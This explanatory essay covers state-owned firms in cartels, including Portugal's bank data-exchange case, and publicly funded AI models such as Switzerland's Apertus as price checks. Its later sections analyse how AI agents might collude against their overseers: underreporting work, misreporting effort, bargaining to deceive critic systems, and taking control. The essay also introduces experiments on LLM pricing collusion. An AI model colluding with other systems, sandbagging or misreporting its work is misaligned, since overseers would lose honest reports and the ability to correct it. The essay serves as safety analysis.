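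The data covered home loans, consumer loans and business loans. The banks told one another about their spreads, which are the margins they add to a benchmark interest rate, and about any changes they were planning to those spreads. They also shared how much each had lent in the previous month.

Both kinds of information can help banks avoid competing. A bank that raises its spread from 2 to 2.5 percentage points normally risks losing borrowers to a rival that stays at 2. If it learns beforehand that the rival also plans to charge 2.5, most of that risk disappears. The lending figures can then reveal cheating, because a bank that secretly offers discounts will probably show an unusual jump in new loans.

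The legal dispute was about whether the exchange could break competition law by itself, because the authority did not accuse the banks of agreeing on what to charge or show that borrowers had paid more. A specialist Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in July 2024 that it could. Companies are supposed to set their prices without knowing what their competitors intend, and exchanging future spreads removes that uncertainty. The Portuguese court upheld the fines that September.

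But in February 2025, the Lisbon Court of Appeal ruled that the time limit for punishing the banks had expired. A central issue was whether the time limit had been suspended while the European court considered the case. The ruling cancelled the fines without finding that the exchange had been lawful. After that, the Constitutional Court was the only domestic court that could revive them. It reviews whether judges have applied the law in line with the constitution, not the facts of a case.

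None of these rulings establishes whether Caixa would have charged less without the exchange, which is the important question for borrowers. But the case shows that state ownership was not enough to stop the country's largest bank from taking part in the exchange with its competitors.

### Other state-owned firms in cartels

Caixa is one of several state-owned firms that have colluded with rivals. Mota and colleagues list cases going back to 1997, when Spain's competition authority fined a dairy price-fixing cartel led by a state-owned firm. In 2005 officials recommended penalties for all of Tunisia's banks, some of them state-owned, over a price-fixing cartel. In 2008 investigators found that Egypt's National Company of Cement had also taken part in a price-fixing cartel.

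Several collusion cases have involved transport companies that were wholly or partly state-owned. In 2010 the European Commission fined 11 air cargo carriers, three of which were partly state-owned. In 2015 it acted against three logistics companies over rail cargo, including Austria's state-owned railway group. France fined 20 logistics firms the same year for fixing prices between 2004 and 2010. The largest penalty went to Geodis, which belonged to the French state railway. Britain's Royal Mail was also publicly owned when it took part.

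We can't work out how often public firms collude from a list of convictions, because it leaves out firms that competed and firms that colluded without being caught. The convictions do show that public firms have sometimes been leaders or major members of a cartel, rather than small firms that larger rivals pushed into joining. Many of the convicted firms sold ordinary commercial services, such as parcel delivery and air freight, in which a government may want its company to earn as much as a private one would.

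### Why a public firm might agree

Mota and colleagues study a cartel between a public firm and one private firm. The public firm values both its own profit and buyers' gains, with a weight between 0 and 2/3 on buyers' gains and the rest on profit.

This example uses the same demand and rising costs as the earlier ones, with a price of 100 − *Q* and a total cost of *q*²/2 for *q* units. If the government tells the public firm to maximise profit, giving buyers no weight, the two firms form an ordinary cartel. Each cuts its output from 25 units to 20, and the price rises from 50 to 60. Collusion is also easiest to sustain in this case, with a critical discount factor of about 0.52.

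At a weight of one half, the public firm cares equally about buyers' gains and its own profit, and the result is very different.

| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Public firm's output | 50 | 33.3 |
| Private firm's output | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Price | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Profit of each firm | 417 | 556 |

When the firms compete, the public firm makes so much that its last unit costs 50 to make but sells for only 33.3. The private firm could have made another unit for about 17. The agreement moves 16.7 units of production from the public firm to the private one. Buyers pay the same price, but the goods cost less to make, so both firms earn a third more.

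The public firm could not get this result by cutting its own output alone. If it dropped to 33.3 units without an agreement, the private firm would produce only 22.2 to keep the price up, and the price would rise to 44.4. The private firm therefore has to promise to produce more than it would like.

This reverses the usual temptation to cheat. The private firm can raise its profit from 556 to 741 for a year by producing too little, while the public firm is tempted to go back to 50 units to help buyers. The private firm will keep to the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.57, and the public firm will if its discount factor is at least 0.67. Collusion is therefore harder to sustain than between two firms that want only profit, mainly because the public firm is tempted to break the agreement for its customers' sake.

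Buyers even gain when the weight is between about 0.388 and 0.5, because the private firm adds more output than the public firm gives up, so total output rises and the price falls. Below that range, both firms restrict output as they would in a private cartel. Above it, the public firm gives up more output than the private firm adds, so buyers pay more, but production costs fall enough that total surplus still rises.

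A government may have its own reason to favor such an agreement. If the weight on buyers is above 6/11, the public firm loses money when it competes but makes a profit when it colludes. A finance ministry that has to cover those losses might welcome collusion, even if customers had to pay more.

Mota and colleagues credit Wen and Sasaki (2001) with the first study of collusion between a private firm and a public firm that aims to maximise welfare. In that model, the public firm may keep spare capacity to enforce an agreement that benefits society. If the private firm breaks its promise to produce plenty, the public firm can use that capacity to flood the market and eliminate the private firm's profit. The spare capacity works as a threat, like the Navy's idle armor plant, but it is meant to sustain an agreement.

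Mota and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should be careful with cartels that include public firms, since some may be beneficial. That is a fair conclusion from the model, but an authority would struggle to apply it. The benefit comes from moving production away from a public firm whose costs have risen too high, so it disappears if every unit costs the same to make. It also depends on how much weight the public firm gives to buyers' interests. A weight of 0.35 leads to a higher price and a weight of 0.45 to a lower one, so a company accused of price fixing would have a strong incentive to claim the higher weight.

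Output would be a better guide than the company's stated aims. Both firms cut production in an ordinary cartel, while in a beneficial one the public firm cuts production and the private firm expands it. In Portugal, the test would be whether the exchange led the private banks to lend more, at rates no higher than before. The case against the banks did not depend on the answer, and advance notice of one another's spreads would have been just as useful to banks that wanted to raise them.

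## Publicly funded AI models as a check on AI companies

The case for a public AI model rests on what a few large companies might do with their market position, not on proof that they collude. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two thirds of the world market for the cloud computing behind AI. They proposed a federal agency that would build large general-purpose models and offer them to all Americans at a reasonable cost. Private companies would then have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethical standards.

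The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, argues that public AI should be free or sold at cost, so that people always have a good, cheap provider available. It also wants public money spent on shared computing and datasets, which would help small companies enter the market.

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, are more concerned with security of supply. They want the American government to own data centres and run its own models, so that it does not depend on companies whose interests may differ from the country's. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They expect lower prices as a side effect, because companies would have to charge the government less if they knew it could build its own systems. Government experts could also judge whether a contractor's price was fair. This is the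 closest any of these proposals comes to providing a yardstick, and none has publishing costs as its main aim.

When Sitaraman and Pascal wrote, the American government was already testing a more modest scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. They objected that it was small and not truly public. Shared computing may help a university train a model, but it doesn't give an AI company's customers another supplier.

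### How Switzerland built Apertus

Switzerland has built a complete public model, Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with about 11,000 AI chips (GPUs), prompted the decision to build it. The team's main aims were to keep an important technology under Swiss control and to show that a large model could respect data rights, rather than to lower prices.

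Apertus came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training it on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even where older copies of the pages were available. They also changed the training method to stop the model from memorising passages word for word.

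The team published nearly everything, including the model's weights (its finished parameters), the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the dataset. Anyone may use the model commercially. Many other free models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, are only "open-weight", meaning people can download and run them but can't see all the data and code behind them.

The main training run used up to 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours, as much as all of Alps provides in a little over three weeks. If a GPU cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would have cost about $12 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and the supercomputer itself. Running one copy of the model is much cheaper. The weights of the current 70-billion-parameter version take up 132 gigabytes and fit on two of the GPUs in Alps, so a copy would cost about $4 an hour at the same rate, or $35,000 a year, though a busy service would need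 many copies.

These figures make Apertus a partial yardstick, because anyone can multiply them by the going rent for chips to estimate its cost. But an AI company could reply that its own models are much larger, much as the steelmakers disputed the Navy's estimates for armor. Meta reported using more than five times as much computation for its biggest Llama 3.1 model, released more than a year before Apertus. No regulator exists to act on the comparison either, so it would mainly help governments and other large buyers in negotiations.

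### How it compares

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI firm that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. He called two years "enormous" in a field that changes every three months (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). heise's *Apertus tested* drew a similar conclusion from the project's own technical report.

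The team released an improved version in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other free models, with extended reasoning switched off in all of them. The scores are percentages.

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | K2-V2 | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
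| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Meta released Llama 3.3 for free in December 2024. It is the same size as Apertus 1.5 and 19 months older, but it scored higher on all four tests, including the one about Switzerland. Apertus 1.5 scored higher, however, on a test of conversational answers, with 67 to Llama 3.3's 50.

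Apertus 1.5 is strongest in languages that most companies neglect. Bilingual graders from the project team and its contacts, who did not know which model had produced which text, scored the smaller model at 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh. Two rival models scored below 4. Apertus 1.5 is much less suited to tasks with many steps, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design this version's training for them.

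### Who uses it

Ibrahim reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, and that the team knew of at least 70 organisations using it. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate official documents, some of them too sensitive to send to a commercial provider. A Basel news outlet uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

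Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers questions from the city's residents, but had not yet used it in any client's project. The public version of the tool runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, which Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes as the cost-efficient tier of OpenAI's range. For customers like these, a public model has to compete with a company's cheapest product rather than its best one.

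There is no sign that Apertus has made any company cut its prices. One of its leaders, Imanol Schlag, told EPFL that the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its keenest users have unusual needs, such as privacy or support for Romansh, so losing them would put little pressure on the prices a company charges its other customers, as with Chile's pharmacies.

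### Other public models

Public money does not always produce a weaker model. K2-V2, from a university that Abu Dhabi's government founded, did better than Apertus 1.5 on all four tests in the table. But it was poor at following detailed instructions, scoring 31 percent on a test where Apertus 1.5 scored 88. EuroLLM, a multinational project with European Union funding, trailed Apertus 1.5 on nearly every test in the October 2026 comparison, although its largest model has only 22 billion parameters.

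Singapore's SEA-LION project avoids most of the cost of training a model by adapting existing ones, including Apertus, to the languages of Southeast Asia. This works only as long as others keep releasing good models. Taiwan had put more than $7 million into its own model by early 2024, according to Sanders and colleagues, mainly to counter models from mainland China.

These projects have begun to talk about pooling their efforts. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page announced a summit of open-source model builders on "global collaboration". A joint project could afford a larger model than any of these countries is likely to build alone, but its members would have to agree on the model's purpose.

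### Do free private models make a public one redundant?

Private companies already provide a cheap alternative to the leading models. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind, and anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. Inderst and colleagues found that a cartel gains nothing when outsiders can supply any quantity at the same unit cost. Open-weight models come close to meeting that condition, but the supply of chips is limited and the models are not as good as the leading ones.

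Suppose a customer would pay up to $12 for a piece of work from the best closed model and $8 for the same work from the best open-weight model, which costs $1 to run. The customer comes out $7 ahead by using the open-weight model. The closed model's maker can therefore charge no more than $5, and the same is true if all the makers of closed models collude. (For work that no open-weight model can do, this limit disappears.)

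A public model whose work is worth $6, and which also costs $1 to run, would leave the customer only $5 ahead, so nobody would switch to it and the highest possible price would still be $5. Apertus is in roughly this position in most kinds of work, so for now it is redundant as a check on prices.

The situation changes if the makers of open-weight models stop releasing them. They can't take back the copies people already have, but those copies will become outdated. If the closed models improve until their work is worth $20, while the last open-weight model's work is still worth $8, the companies can charge up to $13. A public model that had improved until its work was worth $14 would lower that limit to $7.

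A public model could therefore be worth paying for as insurance, even in years when it has no effect on prices. But the government would have to keep improving it during those years, and it would have to overtake the last free private model before it could lower prices. The Navy could leave its armor plant idle for 17 years and still have a plant, but an AI model that goes even two years without updates is of little use in competing with the leaders.

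Private companies release free models for their own commercial reasons, which may change, and nobody knows how likely they are to stop. The Public AI Network cites Meta's decision not to release one of its Llama models in the European Union as an example of companies withdrawing when they dislike a market's rules. Sitaraman and Pascal deliberately leave aside the debate over open and closed models, so they do not settle whether free private models would meet the government's needs.

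Some buyers also need more than the weights. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the organisation chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what went into it. Xu and colleagues add that its makers publish the principles they trained it to follow, so a user who disagrees with one can retrain the model. But Teo also said that full openness rules out some data and so lowers the model's performance somewhat. Apertus is therefore a weaker competitor on price, though its openness makes it easier to trust.

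### Cost, staff and speed

Sanders and colleagues thought an American agency would need to be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. At $2 per GPU-hour, that budget would pay for more than 130 training runs like Apertus's, if the agency spent it on nothing else.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, considers such plans unrealistic. The critique responds to Sitaraman and Pascal, whose plan covers everything from data centres to applications. Lockwood argues that most of the money would go on duplicating infrastructure on which private industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars. The two estimates differ so much largely because they cover different things. A government could train a respectable model for a small part of $1.65 billion, but serving it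 to a whole country would cost far more.

Sitaraman and Pascal answer the charge that a public AI system would be wasteful by arguing that it would complement private systems and do work that companies neglect, such as safety research. They cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as proof that the government can build difficult things when it has to. These examples are only a partial answer, because neither programme had to compete for staff with a private industry offering much higher pay.

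Lockwood's strongest objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" Sitaraman and Pascal hope for do not exist in AI. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that the government needs to rebuild its technical expertise anyway. Lockwood would rather see the government work through partnerships, as American national laboratories do with the companies that build their supercomputers. The Navy ended up with a similar arrangement when it brought in a private steelmaker to run its armor plant.

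Apertus shows that a public team can attract capable people, but it may not keep them for long. The same three researchers led both versions. Only six of the 17 members of the first core team were also in the second, though at least two others stayed on as contributors. Such turnover is normal at universities, where doctoral students graduate and leave, but it means that much of a new team has to learn the work while competitors carry on.

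Speed is a related problem. The first Apertus relied on data that ended in the spring of 2024, more than a year before its release. The team told ti&m, a Swiss software company, that it planned to release two versions a year, but the first update took ten months, and Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027. The team also shares the Alps computer with other projects. For about two weeks during work on version 1.5, another project needed all of Alps in the daytime, so the team could train only at night and on weekends.

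Private companies can also learn from their many users what a model gets wrong. The Public AI Network lists this advantage among the reasons that large firms stay ahead. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the Apertus team made a deal in September 2026 with Proton, a Swiss privacy company, to receive feedback that users of Proton's AI assistant choose to share.

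### Who controls it, and is there a cartel to check?

A government that owns a widely used model could be tempted to interfere with what it tells people. Sanders and colleagues concede that politics can change suddenly, and warn against rebuilding such a system every four to eight years. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the American government's record of spying on civil rights leaders, and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Publishing the weights also offers some protection, because a new government can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. But it can stop paying for the next version, which would be enough to end any effect on prices.

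Lockwood also doubts that the AI industry lacks competition. AI companies were racing one another, their staff were working more than 60 hours a week, and the industry had no clear path to profit. These conditions would be unlikely if a cartel were successfully holding prices up. Sanders and colleagues answer with the example of ride-hailing, where investors subsidized fares until competitors had gone and the survivors could charge more. If AI follows that pattern, low prices today are weak evidence that prices will be low in five years. But free open-weight models make that pattern harder to repeat, because a company that raises its prices later will still have to compete with all the models already in circulation.

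Proponents have a stronger case about chips and cloud computing, where Sitaraman and Pascal count one dominant chip maker and three large cloud providers. A public model that rented computing from those providers would depend on its rivals' prices, as Dish depended on T-Mobile's. Switzerland avoided the cloud providers by owning the Alps supercomputer, but still had to buy the chips from Nvidia. A government that mainly wants lower prices might therefore do better to start with public computing, which would also make it cheaper for other organisations to run existing free models.

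## The argument over whether independent AI systems could check an AI coalition

A public AI model such as Apertus competes with companies that need customers for their revenue. A rival would find it harder to check AI agents that acted together against the people they worked for. Unlike collusion among armor makers or oil exporters, such coalitions have no history, so the debate over whether independent AI systems could check one rests mostly on reasoning rather than past cases.

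The hope that AI systems could check one another is common. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that people might use some AI systems to critique, supervise and even rewrite others, and that the right set of "checks and balances" might work even if no single system was safe.

### What plays the part of the price

An AI coalition might not charge money, so the closest equivalent to a cartel's price is the terms on which its agents work for people: how much computing power or authority they ask for, how hard they try, and how honestly they report on their work. Output is the useful work they do. Like a cartel, they could hold some of it back, for instance by doing a job badly and reporting that it was difficult. Spare capacity is the computing power and access that an independent system could use to take over their work.

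Suppose people ask the coalition's agents for a piece of software. The agents report that it needs 1,000 hours of computing, finish it in 400, and use the other 600 for their own purposes. People who can't judge the work can't tell that this has happened. If an independent system does a similar job in 450 hours, they have good reason to question the agents' estimate. A system that serves only as a yardstick can be quite small. A system that had to protect people from agents who refused to work would be much larger, because it would have to take over every essential job.

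This comparison assumes that the coalition wants something from people. A cartel needs its customers, and customers it overcharges this year can look for another supplier next year. AI agents might want control instead of revenue, and once they had control they would no longer need customers. A check that failed one year in ten would work quite well against a cartel. But it would have about a 65 percent chance of failing at least once in a decade, and one failure might be enough for a coalition that wanted control to take it.

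People can also copy software, which they can't do with a steelworks. An independent system could grow as fast as its keepers found chips to run it, and a cartel has little to gain when outsiders can expand cheaply. But the coalition could grow in the same way, and its twenty agents might all be copies of one model. Rival firms are always tempted to take each other's customers, but copies with the same goal, like branches of the same shop, may have little reason to undercut one another.

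Finally, the coalition may be more capable than the people who keep the rival system. Naval officers could work out roughly what armor cost to make, but people in charge of advanced AI may not be able to make a comparable check. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares them to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. A second adviser might help the child, but the child would still have to decide which adviser to believe.

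### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Many researchers have assumed that very capable AI systems, if told to check one another, would conspire instead. The main argument against this is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler wanted to get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without having to trust any one of them. He argues that collusion depends on conditions that people largely control when they build the systems.

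| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that works even if some refuse | A scheme that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few channels for communication |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly out of sight |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

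Drexler added the row about communication in 2022 and kept it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

Much of this matches the economics of cartels. For identical firms that compete on price, the lowest discount factor that can sustain collusion rises from 1/2 with two firms to 19/20 with twenty. Firms that make only one decision have no future profit to protect.

The row about refusal matters most for a check on a coalition. Suppose some AI systems try to pass off a harmful plan as a good one, and each critic that examines it has a 30 percent chance of objecting. If the critics decide independently, the chance of at least one objection is 51 percent with two critics and 97 percent with ten. If all ten are copies that behave alike, the chance stays at 30 percent.

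Drexler also argues that developers would choose most of these conditions anyway. Anyone who wants a good answer will ask several systems for proposals and others to find faults in them. They will also naturally give each system only the information its task requires, and reuse a fixed model that retains nothing from its previous task. If so, developers would need to do little extra to protect against collusion.

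In the worst case Drexler considers, each system is clever enough to guess that others like it exist, and expects them to join it in deceiving people. He answers that such a system would also guess that very different systems exist, some of them with the job of catching it, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

His 2019 report says that the potential for collusion falls as the number of systems rises, but his later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* says only that adding systems can make collusion harder. It also places the systems in something like an ordinary organisation, where several compete to draft plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other systems, and specialised agents carry out limited tasks.

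In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler puts more weight on a different argument, that AI systems need not want to collude in the first place. Developers train them to perform tasks, not to survive, so they need not have a "self" or common cause to promote. The 2019 argument was about making collusion a bad bet for systems that might want to collude. Either argument would be enough if it were right, but the newer one will not reassure anyone who doubts that developers can control what an AI system wants.

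Drexler draws support from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had complained that nobody had spelled out why collusion should be so hard to prevent. Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* points out that self-driving cars already combine parts that developers optimise for different things, such as vision and route planning. Even so, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* begins by accepting that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity.

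### Yudkowsky's reply

That title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he imagines twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person), each with different goals. He expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

Members of a cartel trust each other only as far as they can watch and retaliate. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could trust each other further, because they could work out what the others would do by reasoning about their code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they could not take part in the bargain.

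He gives the example of an AI that designs machines and secretly wants to make staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half of everything it won with any checker that approved its designs, and a checker able to verify that commitment would do better by accepting. Having different goals wouldn't necessarily keep the checker honest, because the two AIs could make both staples and paperclips. Only exactly opposed goals would rule out such a bargain, and nobody knows how to train an AI system's goals that precisely.

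A small game shows why this threatens Drexler's argument. Two AI systems must each decide, a single time, whether to report the other to their keepers. Each gets 3 points if both stay silent and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Reporting earns more points whatever the other does, so two ordinary players would both report and get 1 each. Now suppose each can read the other's program, and each follows the rule "stay silent only if I can prove that the other will". A system that switched to reporting would no longer get 5, because the other would see the change and report too. Both therefore stay silent and get 3.

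Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter otherwise hopeful about a world of many AIs, cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs that can inspect each other might cooperate where people would expect them not to. Such programs would not need future interactions in which to punish each other, so limiting them to a single decision would not help prevent collusion, and the critical discount factor would no longer matter.

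However, the argument applies only to systems capable enough to reason about one another in this way. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers whose workings even its developers don't fully understand, and proving something about it is far harder than proving something about a short program, though more capable systems might eventually manage it. Until then, Yudkowsky's point doesn't rule out checks among weaker systems, but it does imply that those checks could fail without warning as the systems improve.

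*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems would not need proofs to ally against humans. In its main example, two rival colonial powers discover a tribe, which offers to help one of them against the other. But the powers understand each other better than they understand the tribe, and they meet far more often. Each soon learns about the tribe's offers, and they reach a deal with each other that is better for them than anything the tribe can propose. AI systems could likewise negotiate with one another much faster than with people.

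This is a good reason to expect people to get poor terms, but it does not make an alliance against them certain. Siam stayed independent between the British and French empires, though it lost territory to both. One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* objected that AI systems which partly shared human interests would naturally form a coalition around humanity, and that the other systems would ally against that coalition only for convenience. That could happen, but only if developers had already given some systems partly human interests.

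### Two systems or many

A middle position is that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups of systems, but Yudkowsky's holds when two highly capable systems face each other with few restrictions. Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, is an example of the second case. The two systems might have a reason to cooperate even though only one can win the verdict, because both might gain something else by misleading the judge.

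In the example of the critics, the chance of an objection was 97 percent with ten independent critics. If there is also a 20 percent chance that all of them arrive at the same bargain and stay silent, the chance of an objection falls to 78 percent, and even a thousand critics could not raise it above 80 percent. Yudkowsky in effect expects the chance of a common bargain to approach 100 percent as AI systems become more capable. Drexler thinks people can keep it low by making the systems different enough. Adding more systems helps only to the extent that Drexler is right.

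The middle position weakens the case for a single standing rival. If a coalition negotiates as one, it and an independent system are in a two-player contest, however many agents the coalition has, and the coalition has to win over only one outsider. Several independent systems would be harder to win over, especially if their keepers also isolated them from one another. But they would cost more and could form a coalition of their own.

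### Can people choose the differences?

Drexler's argument depends on developers building systems that differ from one another, but most of the industry's incentives discourage this. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes an industry that organises its research around building the most powerful single model. Developers have learned from experience that a larger model trained on more data will be better. Benchmarks rank single models, and a top score attracts investment, staff and customers.

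The two philosophers argue that this is a mistake, because diverse teams of AI agents would make more discoveries. Members of such a team search different parts of a problem, and some keep working on unpopular ideas. For example, after an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers, most researchers blamed stomach acid, but a few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation until they could prove it.

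This supports Drexler's view that diversity is worth having for ordinary reasons. But Singer and Garzino Demo want agents that think differently and work well together, and such a team could be as good at collusion as at science. A check on a coalition also needs agents with different incentives, which a developer interested only in discovery has no reason to provide.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists important questions on which Drexler has said little. One is when people would want AI agents rather than systems that only answer questions. An agent that manages a project for months has to remember what it did and whom it dealt with, and repeated dealings make tacit collusion possible. Another is what happens if only a few developers can afford the largest models. Ten critics built from three developers' models would be closer to three independent critics than to ten.

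Letting any one critic block a plan can also block sound plans. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound plans, about 40 percent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. People then have to decide which objections to ignore. If they can't follow the dispute, they will need another AI system to advise them and will have to decide whether to trust that one too.

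Drexler has less to prove than Yudkowsky, because he has to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, whereas Yudkowsky claims that none would work on sufficiently capable systems. But people who depended on a particular arrangement would need to know that it prevents collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, is still looking for general results on what makes collusion between AI agents easier or harder, including their similarity, their number and how they communicate. Drexler's table is therefore best read as a list of plausible hypotheses, some of which researchers have begun to test.

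### What a standing check would need

An independent system would need ability comparable to the coalition's to judge or replace its work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure, because people would rely on the whole arrangement rather than any single part. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives some reason to think that suitable rivals will exist. He expects several AI systems of similar strength rather than one dominant system, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and leads between competitors are narrow.

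Somebody would still have to pay to build another leading model and keep improving it, which would cost far more than Apertus did. A more capable rival would also do more damage if it turned against the people running it. *Resilience via fragmented power* proposes a "policeman" AI that lets other systems exist as long as they don't gather too much power. A policeman strong enough to enforce that rule would need limits on its own power, which is another argument for having several.

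The independent system would also need separate training and separate operators. Drexler's conditions cover the training, since they require systems with different histories, knowledge and goals. It would be much cheaper to adapt an existing model, as Singapore's SEA-LION project does, or to train a new one on the coalition's answers, but the resulting system might share the coalition's tendencies and weaknesses.

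The Foresight Institute's model for the operators is the United States Constitution, which gave institutions limited powers and set them against one another. The institute accepts that this makes decisions slower. Portugal's state bank exchanged data with its rivals even though it had a different owner, so the operators would also need rules about what they could share and some reason to obey them.

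A coalition could defeat its rival without any bargain if it could cut off the rival's computing power. Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal for publicly owned data centres would help prevent this, although they made it for other reasons. Foresight adds that computer security should hold however intelligent the attacker is. It points to seL4, a small operating-system core that lets specialised programs work together under simple fixed rules.

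At $2 per GPU-hour, keeping 10,000 GPUs available would cost about $175 million a year. Unlike an oil reserve, the GPUs would not run out after a few months of use, but they would need electricity, repairs and network connections. If the coalition's agents ran the power grid, even a publicly owned data centre would depend on those agents.

The rival would also have to work regularly to be ready when people needed it. In the organisations Drexler describes, competing systems propose and criticise plans every day. The direct cost could be modest. If an independent system did a tenth of all the work and charged 20 percent more for it, the total bill would rise by 2 percent.

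Regular use creates another difficulty, because systems that deal with each other every day have more chances to collude. Drexler would avoid this by using fixed models that remember nothing between tasks. Without memory, the models would be less useful for long projects, and their keepers would still have to replace them often enough to keep up with the coalition's improvements.

### A reason not to join

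This preparation would be wasted if the independent system preferred to join the coalition. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AI systems to dislike risk, so that people could often pay them not to rebel. It expresses cautious optimism that this can work, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

Suppose an AI system receives 10 units of resources for staying out of a coalition. If it joins, it gets 100 units if the coalition wins and nothing if it loses. A system that cares only about its average gain will join when the chance of winning is above 10 percent. A risk-averse system might value resources by their square root, so that 100 units are worth only about three times as much to it as 10. It will join only if the chance is above 32 percent.

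Now suppose the coalition has a 40 percent chance of winning if an independent system joins it and a 20 percent chance if the system stays out. While the system stays out, a payment of 10 units is enough to keep ordinary risk-averse agents from joining. The system itself needs more, because joining would double the coalition's chance. Leaving aside the risk that the coalition wins without it, its keepers would have to pay it at least 16 units to stay out if it is risk-averse and 40 if it is not. The more effective a rival the system is, the more the coalition gains by winning it over, and the more the system's keepers have to offer.

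People would also have to make the offer believable. An AI system would have no reason to stay out of the coalition if it expected people to break their promise or lose the power to keep it, just as firms have no reason to compete if they expect a government to nationalise them anyway.

The Foresight Institute hopes that trade would make special payments unnecessary. If every AI system is a small part of a large economy, each has an interest in protecting the rules that let it deal with the others. Foresight warns that this could fail if one participant became almost as large as the rest of the world combined, as a successful coalition could. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to both Foresight and Yudkowsky, adds that AI systems might respect checks and balances among themselves and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

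*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful, arguing that powerful agents with clashing goals nearly always settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. That claim is about agents that all have power, so it applies to people only while they have something to offer or withhold. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also relies on trade between people and AI systems, and one of its authors conceded in an online discussion that conditions could change so that neither side gained from trading. An independent system would then stay loyal only if its developers had trained it to, so they would have had to solve, for that one system, the problem that using an independent system was supposed to avoid.

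## What experiments show about collusion and independence among AI models

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already test whether existing models collude. Most experiments put AI models in charge of rival firms in a simulated market, tell each one to earn as much as it can, and track the prices they set. A few add a different kind of seller. Other studies measure how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, which matters when using one model to check another.

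### High prices without instructions to collude

In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer published an experiment in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 ran competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy set a price, then saw the other's price and the quantity it had sold itself. Each could leave notes for itself but could not send messages to the other. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, calculates that when a unit costs 1 to make, ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

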